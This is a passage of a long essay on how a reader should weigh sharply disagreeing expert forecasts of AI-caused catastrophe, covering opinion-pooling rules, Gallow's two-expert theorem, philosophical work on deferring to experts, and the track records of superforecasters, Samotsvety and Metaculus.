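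This may not carry over to AI risk. The post points out that a very low probability may be where the forecaster started rather than the result of strong evidence. To someone who starts from how rarely species like ours have faced such a threat, 25% is the surprising claim. Pooling the odds also makes the answer depend heavily on whether the low group says 1% or 0.1%. Brier scores barely test that difference, so a reader who trusts the groups only for their track records has a reason to prefer the average.

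### Gallow's theorem

Both rules run into a difficulty when a reader plans in advance how to use the forecasts. Gallow (2018), in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, imagines someone who has not yet heard what two weather forecasters will say about rain. Write *A* for the first forecast and *B* for the second. Four conditions all look sensible:

1. The person isn't certain that *A* and *B* will be equal.
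2. On hearing only that *A* is *a*, the person would give rain the probability *a*.
3. On hearing only that *B* is *b*, the person would give it the probability *b*.
4. On hearing both, the person would adopt the weighted average α*a* + β*b*, where α and β are fixed positive weights that sum to 1.

Gallow proved that nobody whose beliefs obey the laws of probability can satisfy all four conditions. To see why, suppose someone hears only that *A* = *a*. Their probability for rain must then equal the probability they would have, on average, after also hearing *B*. By the fourth condition, this average is α*a* + βE[*B* | *A* = *a*], where E[*B* | *A* = *a*] is the value they expect *B* to have given that *A* is *a*. The second condition requires this to equal *a*. Since α + β = 1, E[*B* | *A* = *a*] = *a*. The same steps with the forecasters swapped give E[*A* | *B* = *b*] = *b*.

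The first of these results means that E[*AB*] = E[*A*²], and the second means that E[*AB*] = E[*B*²]. Therefore

E[(*A* − *B*)²] = E[*A*²] − 2E[*AB*] + E[*B*²] = 0.

A squared difference is never negative, so its expected value can be zero only if the person is certain that the forecasts will be equal. That contradicts the first condition.

Schwarz's blog post *How to serve two epistemic masters* explains the result informally using extreme forecasts. Suppose each AI group will announce either 1% or 25%, and the reader plans to average the two forecasts. The reader hears 1% from the first group and thinks there is a 30% chance that the second will say 25%. The reader then has a 70% chance of ending at 1% and a 30% chance of ending at 13%, so the reader's probability now should be 4.6%. It should be 1% only if the second group is certain to say 1% too, because that group can't say anything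 lower to offset a possible 25%. Similarly, if the reader hears 25% first and thinks there is a 30% chance that the second group will say 1%, the reader's probability should be 21.4%.

The theorem rules out planning to average the superforecasters' and Samotsvety's figures if you would also have adopted whichever one you saw first. It still allows you to settle on 13% after hearing both. Anyone who expects skilled forecasters to disagree and intends to average them should already adjust the first number they hear towards what they expect from the others. The same applies to a reader who wants to average their own considered estimate with a group's, since the reader can be one of the two forecasters.

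Changing the rule doesn't remove the problem. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in a paper also called *How to serve two epistemic masters*, prove the theorem for every rule whose result is strictly between the two forecasts when they differ and equal to them when they match. This includes the geometric mean of odds. Their proof assumes that each forecaster can give only a finite number of answers, which is true of people who report rounded percentages. *A Trilemma about Deference, Judgment Aggregation and Disagreement* extends the result to any finite number of experts.

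The *Trilemma* credits Gallow and Bradley (2017, *Learning from others*) with independent proofs of the two-expert result. Dawid and Mortera (2020, *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*) found a mathematical error that invalidates Bradley's main result, but Gallow's argument does not rely on Bradley's.

### Ways out of the theorem

Gallow would give up the rule that you adopt a forecaster's probability when you have heard only that forecast. In his example, each forecaster will put the probability of rain at either one-third or two-thirds. Someone who averages the forecasts can hold consistent beliefs by giving rain a probability of 5/12, instead of one-third, after hearing a single forecast of one-third. Gallow also considers ranking the forecasters so that one overrides the other whenever they disagree, which amounts to siding with one group.

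Letting the weights depend on the forecasts does not solve the problem in general. The contradiction in Gallow's example comes from applying the averaging condition only to cases where the forecasters agree, and in those cases the average is the same whatever the weights are.

Wroński and Gyenis calculate how closely someone can follow both forecasters. In one case, Al forecasts either 20% or 80%, and Bert either 40% or 60%. Someone who weights Al at 0.4 and Bert at 0.6 can match Bert exactly and stay within about 13 percentage points of Al, giving 33% when Al alone says 20%. The deviation can shrink to 0.2 points when the forecasters' possible answers are closer and disagreement is unlikely. Neither condition holds for AI risk, where the groups were far apart. Small errors also matter more when forecasts are low. An error of a few percentage points is harmless for a forecast of 40% but several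 times the size of a forecast of 1%.

Wroński and Gyenis also show that if one forecaster's possible answers reach lower or higher than the other's, a reader who pools by an in-between rule can't match that forecaster perfectly and must adjust the forecast. They imagine a parent asking two kindergarten teachers whether a child's cookie had peanut filling. Dan remembers only the cookie's colour and will say 40% or 60%. Eve remembers only its shape and will say 30% or 70%. A parent who plans to pool the answers can take Dan at his word when he speaks alone, but not Eve. The low-estimate group is in Eve's position at the bottom of the range, so a reader who plans to pool should treat its number as somewhat too low. Wroński and Gyenis find it troubling that whether one can trust Eve depends on Dan, and suspect that the matching conditions don't capture what trust is.

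Another solution is upco (short for "updating on the credences of others"), a rule that can give results outside the range of the forecasts. It multiplies the odds without taking a root, and it lets the parent trust both teachers. If Dan says 40% and Eve says 30%, the parent concludes 22%, because each answer is separate evidence against the filling. But upco fails for other pairs of forecasters. If one will say 70% or 80% and the other 60% or 90%, someone using upco can't match the first forecaster perfectly, although someone using an average could.

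Wroński and Gyenis tried a richer mathematical framework, in which statements about the experts' probabilities are themselves events with probabilities. The framework allowed some strange results. In one example, both experts gave a probability of 80% and the person deferring to them concluded 50%. In another, the experts gave one-half and one-third and the person became certain. Wroński and Gyenis concluded that the framework needs a further condition linking the two experts, but left open what it should be.

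Schwarz thinks we should stop looking for one formula. Suppose one "expert" is the objective chance of rain tomorrow and the other is your own future opinion. You should go with your future opinion if you will have seen the rain by then, but with the chance if you will have stayed indoors and learned nothing. In other cases, a value in between makes sense. Each expert can still be worth matching when considered alone, as long as your response to a disagreement depends on what information would have to lie behind each expert's probability.

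For the AI forecasts, this means asking how each group arrived at its number. Weatherson takes a similar view in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, arguing that a person should try to update on the evidence behind the experts' opinions, and that the right response to two experts depends on how they are related.

### Treating the forecasts as evidence

In this Bayesian approach, the reader uses how far each forecast has moved from its starting point. Suppose both groups began with the reader's prior, found different evidence, and updated correctly. Suppose also that, given whether the catastrophe happens, one group's evidence provides no further information about the other's. The reader can then add the two groups' log-odds and subtract the log-odds of the prior, which would otherwise be counted twice because both forecasts include it.

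In terms of odds, the reader multiplies 1/99 by 1/3 and divides by the odds of the prior. The answer varies enormously:

| Prior shared by the reader and both groups | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 77% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 2.9% |
| 25% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.34% |

If everyone started with a prior of 1%, the low group found nothing that changed its forecast, and the high group found evidence that multiplies the odds by 33. The combined forecast is then 25%. If the prior was 25%, the high group found nothing and the low group's evidence divides the odds by 33, so the combined forecast is 1%. With a prior of 5%, the low group's evidence divides the odds by about 5.2 and the high group's multiplies them by about 6.3, which gives a combined forecast of 6%.

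The results can fall outside the range of the two forecasts, which is correct if the assumptions hold. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. If they started at 50%, both found evidence against the event, and the combined answer is 10%. If they started at 10%, both found evidence for it, and the combined answer is 50%. An average would give 25% in either case.

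This is awkward for anyone who turned to forecasters to avoid forming a view, because the two published numbers can support almost any conclusion, depending on the reader's prior. A higher prior leads to a lower answer because the table raises the groups' starting point along with the reader's but keeps their final forecasts fixed. If everyone started higher and the low group still ended at 1%, that group must have found stronger evidence against the catastrophe.

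Suppose instead that both groups are known to have started at 5% and the reader starts somewhere else. The reader should work out how far each group moved from 5% and apply both movements to their own prior. Together they raise the odds by about a fifth, so a reader who starts at 1% ends at 1.2% and one who starts at 25% ends at 29%. A higher prior now gives a higher answer, as one would expect. However, the pooled forecasts hardly change anyone's estimate, and the reader can't make this calculation without knowing where the groups started, which a forecast alone doesn't show.

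If both groups have been moved by the same argument, adding their log-odds counts that argument twice, just as it would count the prior twice. Subtracting the log-odds that someone should hold given both the prior and all the shared evidence corrects for this. For example, if everyone starts at 1% and evidence known to both groups justifies raising this to 5%, the combined forecast is 6%, rather than the 25% that comes from ignoring the shared evidence.

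The two groups probably shared most of their information about AI risk. Both had heard the main arguments, and neither seems to have had much private evidence about what AGI would do, so most of the disagreement must come from how they interpreted the same material. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities when people have separate private information, and taking a geometric mean when they interpret the same information differently. The geometric mean in the example is 5.5%. They think arithmetic averages are justified only procedurally, as a fair way to represent everyone's opinion.

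But Dietrich and List's argument does not cover a reader who thinks that one group has interpreted the evidence well and the other badly, which seems to better describe someone deciding whom to defer to. For that reader, the average is the expected value of the right answer given uncertainty about whose judgment is sound, rather than just a fair compromise. The average is 13% if they have no preference between the groups, and any lower figure requires a reason to put more trust in the group with the lower forecast.

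## Setting track records aside and judging the arguments

Both groups have good track records, so skill alone can't determine which to defer to on AI risk. Pooling their forecasts requires choosing how much weight to give each group, which raises the same problem. The remaining option is to examine the reasons behind the forecasts and judge which are better.

Philosophers have studied a general form of this problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can be justified in trusting one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. His novice either has no opinion on the subject or has too little confidence in it to test the experts against it. Goldman considers five sources of evidence that such a person might have:

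- the arguments each expert gives, including criticisms of the other
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including formal credentials
- interests and biases that could distort an expert's view
- the experts' past records.

### Applying the five sources to the two groups

Novices can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because they can't tell whether its premises are true. Goldman calls such premises esoteric. Some contain technical terms the novice doesn't know, but others are easy to understand and still impossible for a novice to assess. Much of the AI dispute is about premises of the second kind. A novice can understand the claim that a very capable AI system would seek power whatever its goals, or that it would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, but can't tell whether either claim is true.

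How experts argue can also be indirect evidence of who knows more. A novice who can't check the experts' answers still has some reason to trust one who answers every objection over one who leaves several unanswered. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show skill in debating. This test could in principle help a novice choose between the superforecasters and Samotsvety, but it needs an exchange between them. The nearest substitute is FRI's 2023 debate, where neither side moved much, so apparently neither raised an objection that the other felt unable to answer.

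Agreement from other experts counts for less if their opinions aren't independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that expert X will call a risk high if it is high, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Hearing X call it high multiplies the odds that it is high by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Agreement from an equally reliable, independent expert, Y, would multiply them by 4 again. But if Y repeats X's opinion nine times out of ten, whether or not X is right, the two opinions together multiply the odds by (0.8 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9), which is still 4. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Y can meet this condition by checking X's reasoning for flaws that X missed.

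Other specialists don't clearly support either group of forecasters on AI risk. In odds, the XPT AI experts' 3% for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' figure and about one-eleventh of Samotsvety's figure for takeover. Goldman thinks that when experts are this divided, novices usually have no good reason to side with the majority, because they don't know how reliable or independent the people on each side are.

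The superforecaster label is an outside appraisal that seems to favour the people who hold it, but it is based on past scores, so it mostly repeats what their track record already shows. Goldman treats an ordinary credential as a sign that established experts found someone competent in their field's methods and basic facts. The superforecaster label does not certify anyone as a judge of what AGI would do.

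Goldman illustrates the effect of financial interests with a study of cancer-drug research, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Critics suspect Samotsvety of a different bias, a shared outlook, which Goldman thinks is harder for outsiders to detect. Evidence of bias could in principle be a reason to trust one group over the other. But leaving out the six Samotsvety members with a strong background in effective altruism still gives an estimate of 14%, far above the superforecasters' estimate.

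Goldman thinks past records may be a novice's best evidence about which expert to trust. He gives the example of a prediction that a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only a specialist can make that prediction now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to check it. A novice who sees many such predictions come true can infer that the predictor has special knowledge. Forecasting tournaments apply the same idea systematically, and a large set of questions answered by both groups could show which is more accurate on questions of that kind. The reader would still have to decide how closely those questions resemble the one about AGI.

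Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a novice can't make that decision reliably. If new brake pads work, the car's owner learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Levy finds a similar difficulty with all five of Goldman's criteria. Only someone who knows a field well can tell whether its members agree too readily or whether its funding distorts their conclusions. He therefore thinks that people use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. On this view, readers will believe they are following the evidence, but those who respect academic forecasting research will trust the XPT and those who respect the people around Samotsvety will trust Samotsvety.

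Levy seems too pessimistic about the track records themselves. His main examples are disputes like the one over climate change, where dishonest parties imitate the signs of expertise and contest the data. Forecasting scores are much harder to fake because they come from a fixed formula and mostly uncontroversial outcomes. His argument is stronger on whether the records are relevant to AI risk, because people who know a great deal about both forecasting and AI still disagree about what a good record on political questions shows.

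### Whether only an expert can test an expert

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes fields in which only an expert can recognise another expert. He calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders can't test expertise in it and no other field that they can test depends on it. Aeronautical engineering isn't an island, because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Outsiders can't judge the results of particle physics, but it isn't an island either, because nuclear engineers rely on it to build reactors, and outsiders can see that the reactors work. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands.

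Nguyen does not discuss AI, but his conditions are useful for examining it. Outsiders currently have no direct test of who is right about long-run AI risk, partly because the outcome is not yet known. Anyone alive in 2100 will know whether AI has killed nearly everyone, but that is too late to help today's reader choose a forecaster. Moral advice differs in that a morally obtuse person might never recognise which advice was good.

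Outsiders can test some related fields, notably machine learning and short-term forecasting, but success in those fields doesn't depend on the disputed claims the way a working reactor depends on correct physics. A chatbot can work well, and an election forecast can come true, whichever group is right about what AGI would do. Long-run AI risk therefore looks like what Nguyen calls a cognitive swamp, a field that has some tests and some links to other fields, but ones too obscure to be much help. His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

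Expert advice can still be useful in such a field. Nguyen argues that most people who seek advice are somewhere between non-expert and expert, and that someone with partial knowledge can recognise a superior. Nguyen therefore rejects the philosopher Michael Cholbi's argument that non-experts can never identify a moral expert and experts never need one. In one of Nguyen's examples, an academic adviser keeps producing new arguments that the student, after thinking them over, finds better than their own. A reader who has followed the AI debate for some time could assess forecasters this way, if the forecasters publish their reasons.

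However, Nguyen argues that people with different starting views will choose different advisers, so an island cannot have a "public license", a way of ranking experts that everyone accepts. Libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist and still trust different economists. Similarly, both camps in the AI risk debate respect good forecasting scores but rank different forecasters highest.

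The greater danger is what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. People with mistaken views pick advisers whose reasoning seems sound to them, become more confident, and then use that confidence to judge the next adviser. This can happen without laziness or bad faith, and it could happen as easily to an AI sceptic as to someone alarmed about AI. Listening to everybody doesn't reliably prevent it. Nguyen describes Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, in which people let everyone influence them without first judging who was reliable. This produced good results only if the more confident people were also more often right, and otherwise it spread the most entrenched beliefs.

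### How far Alexander let the tournament move him

Alexander lowered his estimate of the chance of AI extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25% after the XPT, and explained why at Astral Codex Ten. He normally lets himself disagree with experts if they have bad incentives or don't understand statistics. He found no serious fault in the incentives, so he checked the forecasters' competence on easier questions. The history of natural plagues suggested a risk of about 20% by 2100, while the experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%. He thought their lower estimates were reasonable given modern medicine. The two groups gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, and disagreed about things that had never happened.

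Alexander also asked whether the 2022 forecasts were out of date. Raising the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe in proportion to the rise on Metaculus since then would bring it only to about 5%. He thought the change would be even smaller, because most participants had already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about its consequences.

He then broke extinction into steps to find where he and the superforecasters disagreed. AI must reach human level, an AI system capable of killing everyone must have that goal, and it must succeed. The tournament had not asked about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so he guessed that the superforecasters gave it about even odds of following AGI. That could explain their lower estimate for catastrophe. To explain their estimate for extinction, he had to suppose that they also thought AI more likely to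 kill many people than to kill everyone. A reader judging the forecasters' arguments has to make many guesses like these if the published numbers don't cover every step.

Alexander contrasted two ideas of what it means to update. On the Inside View, you consider everything relevant, including what the experts think, and report how confident you still feel. If you still feel 33% confident, your probability is 33%. On the Outside View, you wish people who deny the moon landings or reject COVID vaccines would trust the experts over their own reasoning, so you would be a hypocrite not to do the same when you disagree with experts.

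Alexander considered two compromises. One is to dwell on the Outside View and see whether your own confidence changes. The other is to act on the experts' estimate but tell people your own, so that nobody counts the experts twice. If Alexander lowered his estimate because of the XPT and someone then averaged it with the XPT's, the superforecasters would influence the result twice, which is the same problem as Goldman's dependent expert.

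Hearing the forecasters' reasons weakened Alexander's trust in them most. He said he felt tempted to defer when he thought of unnamed experts applying their expertise. But McCluskey, who took part in the tournament, reported objections that Alexander had heard before and thought poor, such as that AI was hype or couldn't understand causality. Alexander's new estimate was the lowest he could bring himself to believe. He added, half-jokingly, that the superforecasters and experts had also refused to update on each other.

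Alexander did not calculate this figure, but it implies a range of weights. He gave the superforecasters between a quarter and two-fifths of the weight if he averaged their 0.38% with his original 33%, but only about 8 to 14% if he pooled the odds.

McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament and disagreed with the people whose reasons he described, so his account is a weak basis for judging 88 superforecasters. The superforecasters' teams also had better arguments, notably that killing everyone would be difficult. Astral Codex Ten quotes a reply that the superforecasters' doubts did not come mainly from expecting AI progress to stall, and that their forecasts on three tests of AI performance in 2030 were much the same as the experts'. Alexander had good reason to reject the objections he heard, but less reason to think that the low estimates depended on them.

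### The case against trusting one's own judgment

People who judge the arguments themselves are relying on their own forecasting, which has a weaker record than either group's. Deference also matters most when the expert's reasons seem wrong, because someone who accepts a proven forecaster's number only after finding the reasons convincing is not really using the track record. Experts' arguments can seem weak to someone who is mistaken, as they do to people who deny the moon landings. Some people may also forecast well but explain themselves badly, in which case their scores are better evidence than their explanations.

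Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes a version of this argument by the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose you know that an authority makes fewer mistakes than you on some range of questions, but you make up your own mind first and then give the authority's answer some extra weight. You are wrong as often as the authority when you end up agreeing with it, and as often as you were before when you still disagree. You can match its accuracy only by always adopting its answer.

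Lackey also describes an experiment that the philosopher Linda Zagzebski uses to support Raz. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subject must guess the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on only 75% of trials, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Raz assumes that the person has no other relevant information, and his argument works better for yes-or-no answers than for probabilities. Suppose a forecaster's estimates are typically off by 3 percentage points and yours by 6, so the mean squared errors are 9 and 36. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated and average out to zero. If you give your own estimate one-fifth of the weight, the mean squared error falls to 0.8² × 9 + 0.2² × 36 = 7.2, so your view deserves some weight even though it is less accurate than the forecaster's.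 If the correlation between the errors reaches 0.5, as it might if you and the forecaster learned about AI from the same essays, giving your own estimate any weight no longer helps.

The same calculation is a problem for Alexander, who gave his own estimate at least 60% of the weight. If the two estimates' errors are unrelated, giving your own more than half the weight makes sense only if it is the more accurate one. He could answer that Samotsvety, whose record he had praised, was close to his final figure, so he was not simply backing himself against proven forecasters.

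### Why some judgment is unavoidable

Raz's argument doesn't clearly apply when two authorities disagree. As Lackey points out, a person who lets an expert's word replace their own reasons needs to choose a reliable expert, and disagreement between experts makes that choice much harder. Before considering any argument about AI, a reader of the AI forecasts has to use their own judgment to decide whether Samotsvety's small team is better than a large certified group, and whether political questions resemble questions about AGI.

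This reply shows that some judgment is unavoidable, but not that all judgments are equally safe. Deciding whether a forecaster's past questions resemble a new one is difficult, but estimating the chance that AGI takes power is probably harder, because it requires knowing how such systems would behave and how people would respond. A reader could reasonably trust their own judgment about the resemblance and still defer to forecasters about AGI.

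Lackey also objects that complete deference leaves no way to reject an outrageous claim. If you defer completely to a pastor as a moral authority, and he says that women are morally inferior to men, his word replaces all your evidence to the contrary. The objection is sound, but it gives a novice little help in rejecting either AI forecast, because neither 0.38% nor 25% is obviously absurd.

### Deferring on some questions and not others

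Readers can also divide the problem and defer on only part of it. Someone thinking about climate policy might defer to climate scientists on warming and to economists on the cheapest way to limit it, but decide for themselves how much weight to give harm to future generations. Similarly, a reader could divide the risk of human extinction from AI into the chance that AGI arrives, the chance that it takes over if it arrives, and the chance that a takeover kills nearly everyone.

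The arrival of AGI is now the easiest part to leave to forecasters. Samotsvety's 73% by 2100 and the 80% that FRI's superforecasters gave in 2026 rest on different definitions, but they are close enough that a reader can use 75% and hardly have to choose between them. For the last step, from takeover to extinction, the reader might rely on the superforecasters, who discussed at length how hard it would be to kill everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that this gives a one-in-four chance that a takeover ends in extinction.

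| Reader's own chance of takeover, given AGI | Resulting chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 40% | 7.5% |

Deferring to forecasters has narrowed the question, but the answer still varies by a factor of forty depending on the reader's own view of what AGI would do. That is also where the two groups seem to disagree most and where outsiders are least able to test them.

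Estimates from different groups may also rest on incompatible assumptions. Alexander raised the possibility that AGI is more dangerous if it comes sooner, because people would have less time to make it safe. Someone who multiplies one group's probability of early AGI by another group's low estimate of the danger may be relying on a danger estimate that assumed a much later date. The calculation needs the estimate that the second group would give if it accepted the first group's date.

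## Is either group measurably more accurate in general?

Evidence that one group is more skilled could exist, because forecasting skill lasts. In the Good Judgment Project, roughly 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. But both groups are much better than ordinary forecasters, so any difference between them may be small and hard to measure.

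### Samotsvety's results on INFER

The best evidence of Samotsvety's accuracy comes from INFER, where its three founders competed as a team. INFER ranks teams by relative Brier score, where zero means no better than the crowd and lower is better. The table's figures come from Samotsvety's *Team achievements* and an earlier version of it, which had different scores for 2021.

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | INFER's "Pro Forecasters" |
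|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | Not given |
| 2021, earlier version | −2.43 | −1.039 | 0.064 |
| 2021, later version | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

Alexander's remark that Samotsvety was about twice as good as the next team fits the earlier 2021 figures. The ratio is 3.7 in the later 2021 figures and nearly 15 in the 2020 figures. Such ratios are a poor measure of skill, because a runner-up that barely beats the crowd has a score near zero, and dividing by it gives a huge number.

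The scores must also be season totals, since no average of Brier scores could be as low as −3.259. A total grows with the number of questions a team answers, and Samotsvety doesn't give that number. If both teams answered 50 questions in 2021, Samotsvety's lead was about 0.047 per question, which would be a big advantage. If they answered 200, it was about 0.012, which would be a modest one.

Total scores also penalise good forecasters who answer few questions, which could partly explain why no superforecaster finished above the three founders. The superforecasters competed there as individuals, whereas the XPT's 0.38% is the median of 88 people's forecasts.

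Most of the eleven people behind Samotsvety's AI forecast were not in that three-person team, but their records elsewhere are strong. Samotsvety lists scores for twelve members on Good Judgment Open, a public platform. Their Brier scores range from 63% to 82% of the median user's on the same questions. They therefore did better than ordinary users, but these scores don't show whether they beat superforecasters.

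Eight of the sixteen members on Samotsvety's list are superforecasters, including four of the eleven who made the AI forecast. The two groups recruit from much the same pool of talent, so a large gap in general skill would be surprising.

### The Ukraine and Delta forecasts

One of the two superforecaster predictions that Lifland doubted in advance was about Ukraine. In early 2022, superforecasters gave an 84% chance that Russia would not invade Ukraine, and Lifland gave 55%. Russia invaded a few weeks later. The superforecasters' Brier penalty was 0.71 and Lifland's was 0.30.

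If Russia had not invaded, the superforecasters' penalty would have been 0.03 and Lifland's 0.20. Lifland's forecast had the lower expected penalty if the chance of invasion, given what people could know at the time, was above 30.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The chance may well have been that high, but we can't establish that from a single outcome.

The other case was the Delta wave of COVID-19. Superforecasters gave a 14% chance that the seven-day median of new cases would pass 140,000, and a 2% chance that it would pass 210,000. The peak was about 150,000, so the 2% forecast earned an almost perfect score, though Lifland called it "crazy low". He also described the case as weak evidence.

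A commenter who had followed COVID closely replied that this question had seemed very easy at the time, and so was probably unrepresentative of the superforecasters' record. Anyone looking for obvious mistakes can find some, even in an excellent group's record. Lifland answered that he had looked at the superforecasters' public dashboard on perhaps 25 to 50 days, and that it showed only about five predictions at a time, so he hadn't searched through many forecasts. That reduces the selection problem, but two remembered failures still aren't a representative sample of the group's forecasts.

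A few questions can account for most of a forecaster's score, even in a proper record. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly INFER, lists Lifland's relative scores on four questions that closed between 8 and 28 February 2022: −0.130 for the invasion of Ukraine, −0.188 for Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm, and almost exactly zero for two questions on Chinese military activity. Samotsvety also reached fourth place on Insight Prediction, a betting site, through a single large bet on the invasion.

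Lifland said he would welcome a fair test, a tournament between Samotsvety and superforecasters on questions fixed beforehand, but none seems to have taken place. Outsiders can't easily compare the two groups using old forecasts either, because most superforecaster predictions are private.

### The 2023 contest

The closest substitute is a contest that Scott Alexander ran on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. About 3,300 people gave probabilities for the same fifty questions about 2023, such as whether Joe Biden would lead the Democratic primary. *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) gives the results as percentiles among the participants.

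| Entry | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Metaculus | 99.5 |
| Samotsvety | 98 |
| Average of the superforecasters who took part | Between 95 and 98 |
| Average of all participants | 95 |
| Manifold, a play-money prediction market | 89 |
| Median superforecaster (of 56) | 70 |

Samotsvety beat the superforecasters here, but there are reasons for caution. One member made the forecasts and showed them to the others, who raised no objections, so the entry was not really a team effort. Samotsvety submitted it late, for legal reasons, and Alexander trusted that the forecasts dated from January. Most contestants could spend only five minutes on each question, and it is unclear whether Samotsvety kept to that limit. The superforecasters were volunteers who answered without discussing the questions with each other, and Alexander averaged their answers.

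Results near the top of such a contest are also unstable. Five of the top fifteen participants from 2022 entered again in 2023, and they finished at the 88th percentile on average. Prediction markets finished at the 99.5th percentile in 2022, but Manifold finished at the 89th in 2023, although the markets were larger that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* adds that the 2023 scoring rule was ambiguous and that a second reading produced different winners.

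Alexander concluded that Metaculus beats superforecasters and, "probably, most of the time", Samotsvety. Fifty questions are too few to support so firm a ranking. One reader noticed that three of the strong performers Alexander singled out (Samotsvety, Metaculus and the superforecaster Peter Wildeford) put AI risk higher than the average superforecaster does. The reader admitted this was a tiny sample and said they might have noticed the pattern because they were worried about AI risk too.

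### Three traps in comparing records

Comparing forecasters' scores on different questions can be misleading. One Samotsvety member has a Brier score of 0.276 on Good Judgment Open and another has 0.208. (The site uses Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so these numbers are twice what the formula used for the other examples would give.) The second member's score is better, but the first member chose harder questions. The median user scored 0.372 on the first member's questions and 0.253 on the second's, so the first member beat the median by 26% and the second by 18%.

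Comparing an individual with an aggregate is just as misleading, because averaging cancels out many individual errors. The twelve superforecasters in Alexander's contest for 2022 had a median score at the 84th percentile, but the average of their forecasts reached the 97th, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023). The average of all 508 participants' forecasts also reached the 84th, matching the median superforecaster. In the 2023 results, Samotsvety led the median superforecaster by 28 percentile points, but it led the average of the superforecasters' forecasts by at most three. The second comparison is the relevant one for a reader choosing between two groups' combined forecasts.

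The third trap is comparing aggregates that were produced by different methods. Suppose everyone in a group says 70% on a hundred questions, and 85 of the events happen. Groups are often underconfident in this way because each person knows only part of the evidence and so stays too close to 50%. The group's Brier score is 0.15. If a statistician extremizes the forecasts by moving them from 70% to 85%, the score falls to 0.1275, a 15% improvement that reflects no new knowledge among the forecasters.

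### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts

The second and third traps undermine the best-known evidence for superforecasters, the claim that they beat US intelligence analysts by about 30%. This claim goes back to a comparison by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which technicalities, Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, examined along with other studies. (The first name is a forum username, and Arb is Yagudin's consultancy.)

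The analysts' forecasts were combined only through the price in their thinly traded prediction market. The Good Judgment Project's algorithm, called All Surveys Logit, took each person's latest answer, weighted it by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Goldstein and colleagues chose this algorithm after seeing the results of about twenty methods, which favours the project slightly, though they say several other methods came within 2% of it.

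When both groups used a market, the project's forecasters only matched the analysts, so most of their famous advantage may have come from the algorithm rather than the forecasters themselves.

The comparison didn't isolate superforecasters either. A commenter pointed out that All Surveys Logit drew on thousands of regular forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin first defended the original wording by quoting a 2017 paper from the project's researchers, which described the result as a win for superforecasters. After this discussion, technicalities and colleagues corrected their text, and Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters.

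Another commenter questioned whether the analysts counted as experts, because analysts tend to specialise but the market let them bet on anything. A specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, may have been betting on the price of the rouble.

In a reply, Good Judgment's director Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and its senior vice president Marc Koehler conceded that no data compare individual superforecasters with individual analysts, or a superforecaster market with the analysts' market. They stood by the narrower result that the project's best methods were 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market on 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. They also noted that a market for superforecasters only, which the project ran a year later, did not differ significantly in accuracy from All Surveys Logit. If the two were equally accurate, they argued, a superforecaster market would probably have beaten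 the analysts' market too, because All Surveys Logit had.

This argument is reasonable but weak. It combines results from two years and two sets of questions, and it treats the lack of a significant difference as if it showed equality.

Only one study in the review, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and it found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters. Warren Hatch, Good Judgment's chief executive, objected that most of the studies in the review included no superforecasters, so they can't show that superforecasters are no better than experts. He is right, but for the same reason, they provide little evidence that superforecasters are better. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the XPT questions that have resolved.

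Both sides had a stake in the answer, since Yagudin co-founded Samotsvety and Good Judgment sells superforecasts. The exchange removes one reason for ranking superforecasters above everyone else, but it provides no evidence that Samotsvety or anyone else is more accurate than they are.

### Metaculus's record

Metaculus publishes its own scores, but the overall figure depends on which questions it covers, so anyone comparing Metaculus with another group could pick the number that suited them. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gave the site's community a Brier score of 0.126, but a reader noticed that the site later showed 0.092 for what should have been roughly the same period. Moving the cut-off date to March 2021 brought the figure back to 0.124.

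Metaculus won the 2023 contest partly because of how it combined forecasts. Its entry gave more weight to users with better records, whereas Alexander took a plain average of the superforecasters. In 2022, a strong Metaculus forecaster had argued that Lifland alone was about as accurate as the whole Metaculus community, so Samotsvety's combined forecasts should beat the community very comfortably. The contest result counts against that prediction because Metaculus beat Samotsvety, though Samotsvety's entry was mostly one person's work.

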